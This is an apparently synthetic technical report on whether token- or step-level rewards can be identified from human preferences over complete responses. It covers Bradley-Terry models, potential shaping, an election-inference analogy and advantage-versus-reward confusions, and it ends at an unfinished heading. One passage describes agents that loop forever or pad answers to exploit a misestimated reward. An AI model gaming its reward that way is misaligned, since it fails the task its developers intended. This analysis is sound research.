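# Can per-step rewards be identified from preferences over whole sequences?

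## Whole-sequence preferences, per-step rewards and the question of identification

A reward model is a program that gives text or behaviour a numerical score meant to reflect how good people would judge it to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that earn higher scores. The human judgements used to train the reward model usually concern complete responses. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Researchers often treat the trained reward model as if it scored each word or each step of a solution. Whether judgements of whole responses can determine scores for their parts is a question of identification, which economists have studied since the 1930s. Election researchers face a similar problem when they use the published results of polling districts to work out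 how different groups voted.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a typical example of the finer reading. They trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with the better summary in each pair marked by people. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on these comparisons and lets one compute an implied reward for every token, the word or word fragment that the model produces at each step. The implied reward measures how much more likely the token has become in its context since before this training. They added two errors, a higher salary and a more senior position, to a correct summary of a post about a job negotiation, and coloured each token of both versions by its implied reward. The invented salary of "250K" and the phrase "management position" stood out, while the other tokens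 had roughly the same colours in both versions.

Rafailov and colleagues read the picture as an early, qualitative sign of credit assignment, the division of a response's score among its steps. But the raters had only chosen between whole summaries and never marked individual words. Enough of these choices might determine a single set of token rewards, or they might fit many sets equally well, with the training method or the model's earlier training selecting the one shown. The picture would look the same in either case, and would be equally convincing to a reader who already knows where the errors are.

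### What raters record, and the Bradley-Terry model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers collect such choices. A labeller talks with a model, sees two candidate answers and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce even graded marks to a binary signal before training, so one comparison contributes a single bit about two texts that may each be hundreds of tokens long. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative, so both may be correct or both wrong. A rater who prefers one answer has not endorsed any particular sentence in it.

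To turn these bits into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model. Call a complete response a sequence, written $\tau$, and call whatever unit receives a score a step. Each step $a_t$ follows a prefix $s_t$, which consists of the prompt and all the steps so far, and earns a per-step reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The total of the sequence is the sum

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t),$$

and the model sets the probability that a rater prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^2$ at

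$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{G(\tau^1)}}{e^{G(\tau^1)} + e^{G(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau^1) - G(\tau^2))}}.$$

The log-odds of the preference equal the difference between the two answers' total rewards. If raters choose answer 1 three times out of four, its total is higher by $\ln 3$, about 1.1. Totals of 1.1 and 0 give the same 75% preference as totals of 101.1 and 100.

A standard reward model takes the whole response as input and outputs one number, which engineers take from the last token. It does not add up contributions from earlier tokens. Researchers introduce that sum when they describe writing as a series of decisions.

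### Writing as a series of decisions

In the token-level decision process that Rafailov and colleagues set out, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because appending the token to the prefix gives the next state. The process starts at a prompt and stops at an end-of-sequence token, after which all rewards are zero. Since a prefix contains its own history, it can be reached in only one way, and the possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. Each per-step reward belongs to one branch, so the token "250K" can earn one reward in a summary of a post that mentions that salary and a different one in a summary of a post that does not.

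Standard RLHF ignores the tree when it learns the reward. It treats the whole response as one action with one payoff, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a bandit problem. The training algorithm still updates the language model token by token, so it needs a signal for each token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a reward of zero at every step except the last, which receives the full score $R(y)$. The same score is then used to update every token, the updates tend to share a sign, and training becomes noisy and unstable. In a long answer with one bad sentence, nearly all the tokens become less likely.

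This is the main practical reason for wanting step scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives others. Developers could score unfinished responses and check a reward model for faults. For example, a reward model built for safety should lower its score where unsafe content appears, and if it doesn't, something went wrong in training. Nikulkov illustrates this with a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers that has a 10 in place of the 8. An ordinary reward model's output fluctuates from token to token, while the output of a model with his modified training drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as later numbers come out right.

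Many methods now score single tokens. According to *TokenRatio* (2026), however, existing methods labeled "token-level" still fit a Bradley-Terry model of whole sequences, and differ mainly in how they distribute the sequence's signal over its tokens. If several ways of distributing the signal can fit the same comparisons equally well, the fit gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Identification

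Statisticians distinguish uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. Identification concerns only the second kind. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed assuming that the full probability distribution of the observations is known, and asking what would still be uncertain.

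Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, turn this into a definition using a set of possible worlds, a rule for what an observer would see in each, and a rule for the value of the quantity of interest in each. The quantity is identified at the observed data if it has the same value in every possible world that would produce those data. For reward models, each possible world is a reward function, the observer sees the preference probabilities for every pair of responses to every prompt, and the quantity of interest is the reward of one token in one context. So the reward of "250K" is identified if it is the same under every reward function that satisfies the chosen assumptions and reproduces those probabilities.

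More data reduces estimation error but does not solve an identification problem. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers and 75 prefer the first. The 95% margin of error on that share is about 8 percentage points. With a million raters, it falls below a tenth of a point, and the estimated difference between the two answers' total rewards becomes correspondingly more precise. But if the comparisons do not determine how each total is divided among its steps, a million raters provide no more information about that division than 100 do.

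Nikulkov's measurements show why accurate predictions of preferences do not establish that per-step rewards have been identified. He trained several reward models from the same starting models on the same 80,000-pair preference dataset, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Among those built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ordinary version picked the preferred response in 90.3% of test pairs and his modified version in 90.4%. When given only the first half of both responses, the ordinary version's accuracy fell to 52.0%, close to chance, and the modified version's to 74.3%. The average squared change in score from one token to the next was 4.27 for the ordinary version and 0.23 for the modified one. The two models' token-by-token scores therefore differ greatly, even though the models are about equally accurate on complete responses, which are all that the raters judged.

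The ordinary model's mid-response outputs never entered its training objective, so they are arguably a by-product rather than a competing account of each token's reward. For the same reason, the model's excellent record on whole responses did not constrain those outputs. The 74.3% figure measures how well the score of half a response predicts the winner, and a score can do that without showing how much reward each token contributed.

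A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. Manski's basic example is missing data. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey respond and half of the respondents answer yes. The share of yes in the whole population then lies between 40% (if every non-respondent would have said no) and 60% (if every one would have said yes), and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this interval. Manski reports that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as all or nothing, and added assumptions until they had a single number to publish.

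Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, brought the newer approach to reward models. They observe that many reward functions can fit the data equally well "even in the infinite-data limit", and that the common response has been to add constraints until only one is left. They describe the whole set instead, and cite Manski's books as precedent. One of these, *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), has a chapter called "Regressions, Short and Long". Cross and Manski (2000), in a paper with the same title as that chapter, give as their leading example inferring how people voted from district-level records. Reward learning theory thus already borrows from researchers who worked on elections, although the two literatures have otherwise mostly developed separately.

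### The same problem in elections

Ecological inference is the attempt to learn how individuals or groups behave from totals for the areas they live in. It is needed to study voting because ballots are secret. Officials publish how many votes each candidate received in a precinct, the smallest district that reports results, and the census gives the precinct's racial make-up, but no record shows how each group voted. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, use the example of a precinct where 150 black and 350 white voters cast 300 votes for the Democrat and 200 for the Republican. If 100 of the black voters chose the Democrat, then 200 of the white voters did too, and the Democrat's support was 67% among black voters and 57% among white voters. If 50 black voters did, then 250 white voters did, and support was 33% and 71%. Both possibilities match the published result,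 but black voters favored the Democrat more than white voters did in the first and less in the second.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call the underlying equation the accounting identity: the result for an area is the average of the group results, weighted by the groups' shares. With $B_1$ for Democratic support among black voters and $B_2$ for support among white voters, the precinct gives

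$$0.6 = 0.3\,B_1 + 0.7\,B_2,$$

one equation with two unknowns. A second precinct brings a second equation and two more unknowns, because its voters may behave differently. As Cho and Manski put it, $I$ precincts yield $I$ equations and $2I$ unknowns, so collecting more precincts never closes the gap. An analyst can close it by assuming that each group votes alike everywhere, at the risk of aggregation bias if a group's behaviour varies with the make-up of the precinct.

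Replace voters with steps and the arithmetic carries over. The following correspondence is original working, not a published result from either field.

| Elections | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Precinct | Sequence |
| Voter | Step |
| Group | Type of step |
| Vote | Step reward |
| Precinct result | Total |

Suppose a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem has three steps of algebra, seven of explanation and a total reward of 6. If $m_1$ is the average reward of the algebra steps and $m_2$ that of the explanation steps, then $6 = 3m_1 + 7m_2$. Dividing by ten gives the precinct's equation, so the same two solutions fit. Algebra can be worth more per step than explanation (0.67 against 0.57) or less than half as much (0.33 against 0.71).

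The analogy with elections is inexact in places. A vote is 0 or 1, so election analysts can rule out some answers by the method of bounds. The Bradley-Terry model puts no limit on a step reward, so an algebra average of −100 also solves the equation, with about 43.7 for explanation. The census supplies the groups in an election, but somebody has to decide what counts as a type of step. Precincts also have no voters in common, while two responses to one prompt may share their opening tokens and those tokens' rewards. This sharing reduces the number of unknowns, but not enough to identify the step rewards. With a vocabulary of two tokens and responses two tokens long, there are four possible responses and six step rewards (two for the first token and four for the second). Even exact totals would give only four equations for six unknowns. For example, reward can move between earlier and later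 steps without changing any total, an operation known as potential shaping.

Preference data are also less informative than election returns, because officials publish each precinct's total, while under the Bradley-Terry model raters' preferences reveal only the differences between totals. Skalse and colleagues prove, for a general class of decision processes, that comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward function as well as exact totals would, except for one further constant. That constant is the same for all sequences because raters in their setting may compare sequences with different starting points. Raters of language models compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant for each prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of the first token in every possible response to a prompt raises all the totals by 5 but changes no preference.

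Identifying even the exact differences between sequences' total rewards depends on the raters' mistakes following the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters err more often when the totals are closer. Skalse and colleagues note that raters who never erred would reveal less, because their choices would show only the order of the totals, not the size of the differences.

In the mathematics example, then, the comparisons do not supply the 6. What they supply, once a second solution with five steps of each type joins the first, is

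$$G(\tau^1) - G(\tau^2) = (3m_1 + 7m_2) - (5m_1' + 5m_2'),$$

where the primes mark the second solution's averages. That is one equation with four unknowns. For $N$ solutions to the same problem there are $N-1$ independent differences and $2N$ averages to find.

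## State which per-step quantity is being claimed

The unknowns in that equation are averages of local rewards, which add up to each solution's total. But when researchers publish a score for a reasoning step, they often mean how the step compares with the alternatives, how much it changed the chance of a right answer, what would have happened without it, or whether it was correct. These quantities can even have opposite signs for the same step. Unlimited comparisons of whole sequences determine only some of them, so whether a score is identified depends on which quantity the researcher claims it measures.

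### Five meanings of a step's score

A local reward is the per-step reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ of the Bradley-Terry model. It depends on the prefix and on what the rater values, but not on what anyone expects to come next. When a program checks only the final answer to a math problem, every step but the last usually has a local reward of 0.

An advantage compares the step with what a policy would usually do at the same point. A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives the probability of each possible next step. For a policy $\pi$, let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected sum of the rewards still to come after prefix $s$, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the same expectation if the next step is $a$. Then

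$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

The change in prefix value is $W^\pi(s_{t+1}) - W^\pi(s_t)$, where $W^\pi(s)$ is the expected final score if $\pi$ continues from prefix $s$. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, traces this measure to RUDDER. This 2019 method predicts the final score from each partial sequence and credits each step with the change in the prediction. VinePPO estimates prefix values by averaging the scores of several sampled continuations.

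If a step's result is certain, as when a model appends text, the change in prefix value equals the advantage under the same policy. The two differ when the result is random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so an optimal policy takes it, and its advantage under that policy is 0 whether it wins or loses. But the prefix value rises by 10.5 after a win and falls by 10.5 after a loss. Similarly, when an AI agent searches the web, the change in prefix value depends on which pages the search returns, while the advantage depends only on whether searching was a good decision.

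A causal contrast replaces the step and compares results:

$$\Delta_t(q,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\,G(\tau^{a_t}) - G(\tau^{a'}) \mid s_t\,\big], \qquad a' \sim q.$$

$q$ supplies the reference action $a'$, which replaces the real step. The downstream protocol $\rho$ specifies the policy that continues, the stopping point, the scoring rule and the treatment of random draws. The contrast equals the advantage $A^\pi$ if the same policy $\pi$ both supplies the reference action and continues afterwards, but other choices give different values.

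A correctness label is 1 if the step follows validly from its prefix and 0 otherwise. It depends on the standard of validity and on who applies it, but not on a continuation policy. In some automatic labeling methods, "correct" refers to a different quantity. Math-Shepherd, a widely copied 2024 method, samples continuations from a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer, so its label records whether the prefix value exceeds a threshold. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, object to treating such labels as local rewards because the labels depend on how the reasoning is likely to continue.

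### A wrong step that the model later corrects

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24 + 9?" in four steps. Step 1 is a plan to multiply first, step 2 gives 17 × 24 = 398, step 3 checks the product and corrects it to 408, and step 4 adds 9 to get 417. The final score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The prefix value is the share of the model's own continuations from that point that would end in 417, and it is 0.6 before step 1.

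| Step | Prefix value afterwards | Local reward | Advantage | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.7 | 0 | +0.1 | 1 |
| 2. 398 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3. Correction to 408 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 | 1 |
| 4. 417 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 | 1 |

The slip in step 2 has a local reward of 0 because only the final answer is rewarded. A human rater who minds the slip even when it is later corrected might give it a local reward of −0.2. The slip's advantage is −0.4 under the model's own policy, but 0 under a perfect policy, which would always catch the error and still reach 417.

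Calculating the causal contrast requires more numbers. Suppose that after step 1 the model writes the right product 80% of the time, and that 80% of continuations from the right product succeed. (This agrees with the table, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7.) If the reference action is to write the right product and the model continues freely, the contrast is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If the reference action is instead to abandon the multiplication and guess, and 10% of continuations from there succeed, the contrast is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. If the protocol keeps steps 3 and 4 word for word, the answer is 417 with either product, so the contrast is 0.

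The local rewards in the table sum to 1, and the advantages sum to 0.4. The difference of 0.6 is the starting value of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt and so cancels in comparisons. Used as a local reward function, the advantages therefore fit the comparisons exactly as well as 0, 0, 0, 1 does.

Yet the comparisons do determine the advantage for a specified policy. The following derivation is original. For text, $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the average total reward of the answers that $\pi$ would write after the prefix and the step, minus the average for those it would write after the prefix alone. Both averages are over complete answers to the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the differences between such answers' totals. With unlimited data, the comparisons therefore establish whether a slip has an advantage of −0.4 for a given model, but not whether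 it has a local reward of −0.4. They don't determine the correctness label either, since a rater may give the same score to a solution with a corrected slip and a clean one.

### What raters' comparisons express

The Bradley-Terry model in the previous section assumes that raters respond to the rewards inside the sequences they see. Knox and colleagues dispute this for segments, which are stretches of behaviour that may stop before the end of a task. The usual partial-return model replaces the total in the Bradley-Terry formula with a segment's partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues instead propose the regret model, in which raters judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. A segment's regret is $\sum_t [V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)]$, where the star denotes an optimal policy. This is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages $A^*$,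 so the model replaces $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $A^*$.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts indifference. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment.

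Knox and colleagues taught participants the payoffs of a delivery game on a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them to test the models. They measured fit by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the vehicle's prospects more.

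This evidence does not apply to complete answers. As Knox and colleagues note, the regret model reduces to the partial-return model if two sequences start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Complete answers to one prompt meet those conditions. Both models predict the same preferences for them, so no number of comparisons can show whether a fitted step score is a reward or an advantage.

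The dispute also arises when raters judge unfinished work. Kim and colleagues argue that people assessing partial reasoning imagine how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They report that training on this assumption improved results on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data. This evidence is indirect, since a method can train better models without describing raters correctly. The regret model also makes a strong assumption about raters. As *SP3O* (2026) points out, they must know the advantage or be able to estimate it.

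Raters may also imagine an imperfect policy. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace $A^*$ with the advantage under whatever policy the rater believes the system will follow. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving safely and another group a video of it crashing, then asked both to choose between fast and cautious drives. With 46 people per group, those who saw the crashes favoured caution more than those who saw safe driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. If raters do judge this way, their comparisons of unfinished sequences depend on the policy they imagine will continue them, which was not recorded.

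The preferences people express depend partly on what developers ask of them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants each segment's partial return and others its regret. Each group's preferences followed the quantity it was shown more closely than a control group's did. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also made their preferences follow it more closely, but for those taught regret, this did not carry over to a new game.

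### Knox and colleagues' identifiability theorems

Knox and colleagues also ask how much could be learned from each preference model if it generated unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments of a given length. They call the model identifiable if any reward function that best fits those comparisons has the same set of optimal policies as the true one, whatever the task and segment length. This is a weaker requirement than identifying each step's reward. For example, doubling every reward changes the scores but not the optimal policies.

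"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that the regret model is identifiable, even if raters never err. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked segments reveal every optimal action in every state.

The partial-return model fails in three situations. First, raters who never err rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss whether the win in the earlier gamble is worth 11 or 9, but the gamble is the better choice only at 11. If raters made Bradley-Terry errors, the two values could be distinguished from their preferences. Second, in tasks of variable length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can turn a penalty of 1 per move into a bonus of 1 and make it optimal never to reach the goal. Third, when segments are one step long,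 preferences carry no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count.

Comparisons between sequences of equal length cannot determine a constant $c$ added to every step's reward, because it changes both totals by the same amount. Comparisons between complete answers of different lengths do constrain it, because adding $c$ to every step changes the difference between a ten-step answer and a five-step answer by $5c$.

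### Using an advantage as a reward

If raters judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by partial return, the developer's "reward model" actually estimates the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the consequences.

With an exact advantage, the mistake leaves the optimal policies the same as under the true reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have less, so an agent that maximizes the sum of advantages takes the best action each time. Learning can also be faster, since each advantage already accounts for later consequences. In simulated grid worlds, agents needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

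Errors in the estimated advantage cause trouble when the best action in some state scores above or below 0 and the agent can affect how long the task lasts. If some loop of actions has a positive sum, the agent gains more by repeating it forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent tries to end the task, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared misusing the estimated advantage as a reward with simply taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's sum predicted which approach did better. Adding zero-reward steps after each finished segment moved the best actions' scores towards 0, but not all the way.

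A language model cannot loop in this sense, because every added token creates a new prefix, but it can still write more steps. If every estimated advantage were 0.1 too high, ten needless steps would add 1 to the sum, as much as a right answer earns in the multiplication example.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a more general result for tasks with a fixed number of steps: the advantage of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as the reward. The gain in expected total from switching to a new policy equals the expected sum of the old policy's advantages over the steps the new policy takes, so maximizing that sum also maximizes the expected total. This does not hold for $Q^\pi$. They construct a task with totals between 0 and 1 in which the policy that maximizes the sum of $Q$-values has an expected total at least 1/3 below the best policy's. In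 the multiplication example, a step that only restates "408" after the correction leaves the chance of success at 0.9. Its advantage is 0 but its $Q$-value is 0.9, so adding up $Q$-values rewards padding.

An advantage that works well in training can still describe the step poorly. The slip's advantage of −0.4 reflects the model's 30% chance of recovering from it. If further training raised that chance to 70% and changed nothing else, the prefix value before the slip would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78, and the same wrong product would have an advantage of only −0.08.

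### What a claim about a step should name

Zhang proposes that researchers attach a standard form, the CA-ID Card, to any claim about credit. The card states the unit, the reference action and the downstream protocol, along with evidence or a test that could prove the claim wrong. The last column of the table below shows a completed card for the claim that writing 398 instead of 408 made a correct answer less likely.

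| Entry | What to declare | Multiplication example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and target | Unit, reference action and contrast | Step 2, against the right product |
| Effective state | Everything held equal before the step | Prompt and step 1, re-entered as text |
| Intervention | Real rerun, logged match or model's prediction | New continuations from both versions |
| Downstream protocol | Continuation policy, stopping point, scoring and randomness | Same model and settings, to a final answer; 1 for 417 |
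| Support and uncertainty | Repetitions and margin of error | 100 continuations each; about ±0.12 |
| Use in training | How the score enters the training signal | None; diagnosis only |

A contrast that had the wrong sign or missed a tolerance set in advance would refute the claim. The card also requires checks with other plausible units and reference actions. The slip had a contrast of +0.2 against the guess, so "step 2 did harm" holds only relative to a better alternative.

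Re-entering the text may not restore everything that affected the original run, such as the model's internal state or the state of an outside tool. Zhang therefore recommends repeating nominally identical runs to measure how much they vary. He gives conditions under which reruns from a restored state identify the contrast, and a case in which text records alone don't determine even its sign. He sorts claims into four tiers of evidence: reruns from a restored state, causal inference from logged data under explicit assumptions, model-based counterfactuals, and predictive proxies. Reward model outputs count as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against actual continuations or interventions.

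## Work out what the comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons of complete answers determine a step's advantage under a specified policy, but not its local reward. A case small enough to solve by hand is the easiest place to see how much they leave undetermined.

### A tree with four answers

Suppose a language model knows two tokens, a and b, and answers a prompt with exactly two of them. The four possible answers have the totals

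$$G(aa)=2,\qquad G(ab)=0,\qquad G(ba)=1,\qquad G(bb)=1.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer aa to ab 88% of the time. They prefer aa to ba 73% of the time, and ba to ab also 73% of the time. They split evenly between ba and bb. An analyst who knows these percentages exactly can recover the gaps between the totals. The total for aa is 2 higher than for ab and 1 higher than for ba, and the totals for ba and bb are equal. All other gaps follow from these three.

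The analyst wants six step rewards. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the rewards of the two possible first tokens, and let $r_{ab}$, for example, be the reward of a b that follows an a. Then $G(ab) = r_a + r_{ab}$, and likewise for the other answers. Three gaps cannot fix six numbers. Every solution has the form

$$\begin{aligned} r_a &= p + k, & r_{aa} &= 2 - p, & r_{ab} &= -p,\\ r_b &= q + k, & r_{ba} &= 1 - q, & r_{bb} &= 1 - q, \end{aligned}$$

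where $p$, $q$ and $k$ can be any numbers at all. Changing $p$ moves reward between a first token a and whatever follows it, and $q$ does the same for b. Changing $k$ raises or lowers all four totals together. The table shows four solutions, each of which predicts the raters' percentages exactly.

| | All reward on the last token | First token earns the best total still possible | First token earns the worst total still possible | Advantages for a coin-flipping policy |
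|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p,\ q,\ k$ | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| First token a | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First token b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a after a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b after a | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| a after b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b after b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solutions differ on whether a or b is the better first token. If a first token's reward is the best total still possible, a beats b by 1, but if it is the worst, b beats a by 1. More raters would not settle this, because the percentages are already exact.

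### Potential shaping

Moving reward between steps in this way is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It starts with a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every prefix. The new reward is

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Each step's reward changes by the potential of the prefix it leads to minus the potential of the prefix it starts from. In the small tree, $\Phi(a)=p$, $\Phi(b)=q$, and the bare prompt has potential $-k$.

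Over an answer of $T$ steps, the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If every complete answer has potential 0, shaping changes each answer's total reward by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This change is the same for all answers to the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

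The condition on complete answers is needed because RLHF differs from the process in the general theory. Skalse and colleagues assume that behaviour continues forever and that a discount factor $\gamma$, strictly between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Their shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, adds a total of $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ over $T$ steps, and the first part of that total approaches zero as $T$ grows. RLHF usually applies no discount, so $\gamma = 1$ and the potential of the final state still counts. Giving aa a potential of 1 and the other complete answers 0 would raise $G(aa)$ to 3 and change the raters' choices. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) accordingly sets the potential of terminal states to zero when the horizon is finite. Without a discount, any other shared value would work equally well, because adding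 a constant to the whole potential then leaves the shaping term unchanged, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes.

Shaping is also the only ambiguity left once raters have compared all the complete answers to a prompt. Skalse and colleagues prove this for their setting, and the following adaptation to text is original. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ fit the same comparisons, so that their totals for the prompt differ by a constant. For any prefix $s$ and any way of finishing the answer from there, let $\Phi(s)$ be the finish's total reward under $r$ minus its total under $r'$. $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the finish, because the totals for complete answers differ by a constant and every finish shares the same prefix. A step's reward is the total from that step onwards minus the total from the next step onwards. Therefore $r' - r = \Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, which is shaping.

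The token rewards that Rafailov and colleagues compute from their DPO model belong to this family. In their derivation, each one equals a local reward plus $V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value in a problem that penalizes departures from the original model. They prove that the shaped rewards produce the same preferences as the unshaped ones if the compared answers start from the same prompt and run to the end.

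Shaping can also add an apparent bonus for length. If the potential of an unfinished answer is the number of tokens so far, shaping adds 1 to the reward for every token except the last, and subtracts the total of these additions from the last token's reward. Someone who reads the scores of an unfinished answer will see a steady reward for writing more, although the raters may not care about length.

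### Counting the free numbers

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and answers of exactly $H$ tokens, there are $V+V^2+\dots+V^H$ step rewards, one for each token in each context. There are $V^H$ complete answers, and comparisons determine $V^H-1$ independent differences between their totals. The differences are independent because each answer has a last step that no other answer contains. Subtracting leaves

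$$1+V+V^2+\dots+V^{H-1}$$

free numbers. That is exactly the number of unfinished prefixes, counting the bare prompt. With ten tokens and answers of length three, for example, there are 1,110 step rewards, 999 identified differences and 111 free numbers.

The same rule holds when answers vary in length. A tree has one step reward for every prefix, finished or unfinished, except the bare prompt. The comparisons determine one fewer independent quantity than there are finished answers, so the number left undetermined equals the number of unfinished prefixes, including the bare prompt.

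The free numbers make up exactly $1/V$ of all the unknowns, which is half in the small tree and one in 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The problem remains for real language models despite this small share, because an answer of $H$ steps has $H$ step rewards and passes through $H$ unfinished prefixes, each with its own free potential. By choosing the potentials from the last prefix backwards, an analyst can give the steps of any one answer any scores and still fit every comparison.

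In the small tree, setting $p=9$ and $k=-4$ gives the two tokens of aa, the raters' favourite, rewards of 5 and −7. It also changes the reward of b after a to −9 and lowers all four totals by 4, so the differences between totals stay the same. For any two answers, the comparisons restrict the step scores only by fixing the difference between the two totals.

### What the comparisons do determine

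Shaping does not change the difference in total reward between any two complete answers to the same prompt. If the two answers begin with the same steps, the rewards for those steps cancel, so shaping does not change the difference between their endings either. When each ending is a single step, this difference compares two individual steps. In the small tree, for example, $r_{aa}-r_{ab}=2$ in every column of the table. In the multiplication example, once the model has corrected the product to 408, comparisons determine how much better it is to finish with 417 than with 418, but not how much the earlier step "398" differs in local reward from "408", since more steps follow.

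The following test, also derived for this report, determines whether a weighted sum of step rewards can be identified. Raising the potential of an unfinished prefix by 1 adds 1 to the reward for the step leading into it and subtracts 1 from the reward for every step leading out. The weighted sum stays the same only if the weight on the step in equals the total weight on the steps out. No step leads into the bare prompt, so the weights on the first steps must sum to zero. When raters compare all complete answers, a weighted sum is identified if and only if it passes this test at every unfinished prefix, including the bare prompt.

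The contrast $r_{aa}-r_{ab}$ passes, since its weights of 1 and −1 cancel at prefix a. The contrast $r_a-r_b$ fails, because a step with weight 1 leads into prefix a and no weight leads out. Adding what follows repairs it. For a policy that picks its second token by tossing a coin,

$$\big(r_a+\tfrac12 r_{aa}+\tfrac12 r_{ab}\big)-\big(r_b+\tfrac12 r_{ba}+\tfrac12 r_{bb}\big)=1-1=0.$$

The contrast is $2-1=1$ for a policy that always continues in the best way and $0-1=-1$ for one that always continues in the worst way. Comparisons fix all three numbers, so they determine whether a is a better start than b once the continuation is specified. The answer can change with the continuation.

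Even the contrast between last steps is of limited use when the steps are tokens. A language model normally ends its answer with an end-of-sequence token, and any other token leaves the answer unfinished. Two answers can therefore have the same prefix but different last tokens only where a length limit cuts the answer off. The contrast becomes available again if the analyst treats the whole final sentence, including the end-of-sequence token, as one step.

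The same reasoning applies to the summary with the invented salary. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one says "250K" where the other says "38K". The difference between their totals need not come entirely from that token, because the words after it follow different prefixes and can have different rewards, even though they look the same. The comparison determines only the sum of the contrast at the salary and all later contrasts.

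### Scores for unfinished answers

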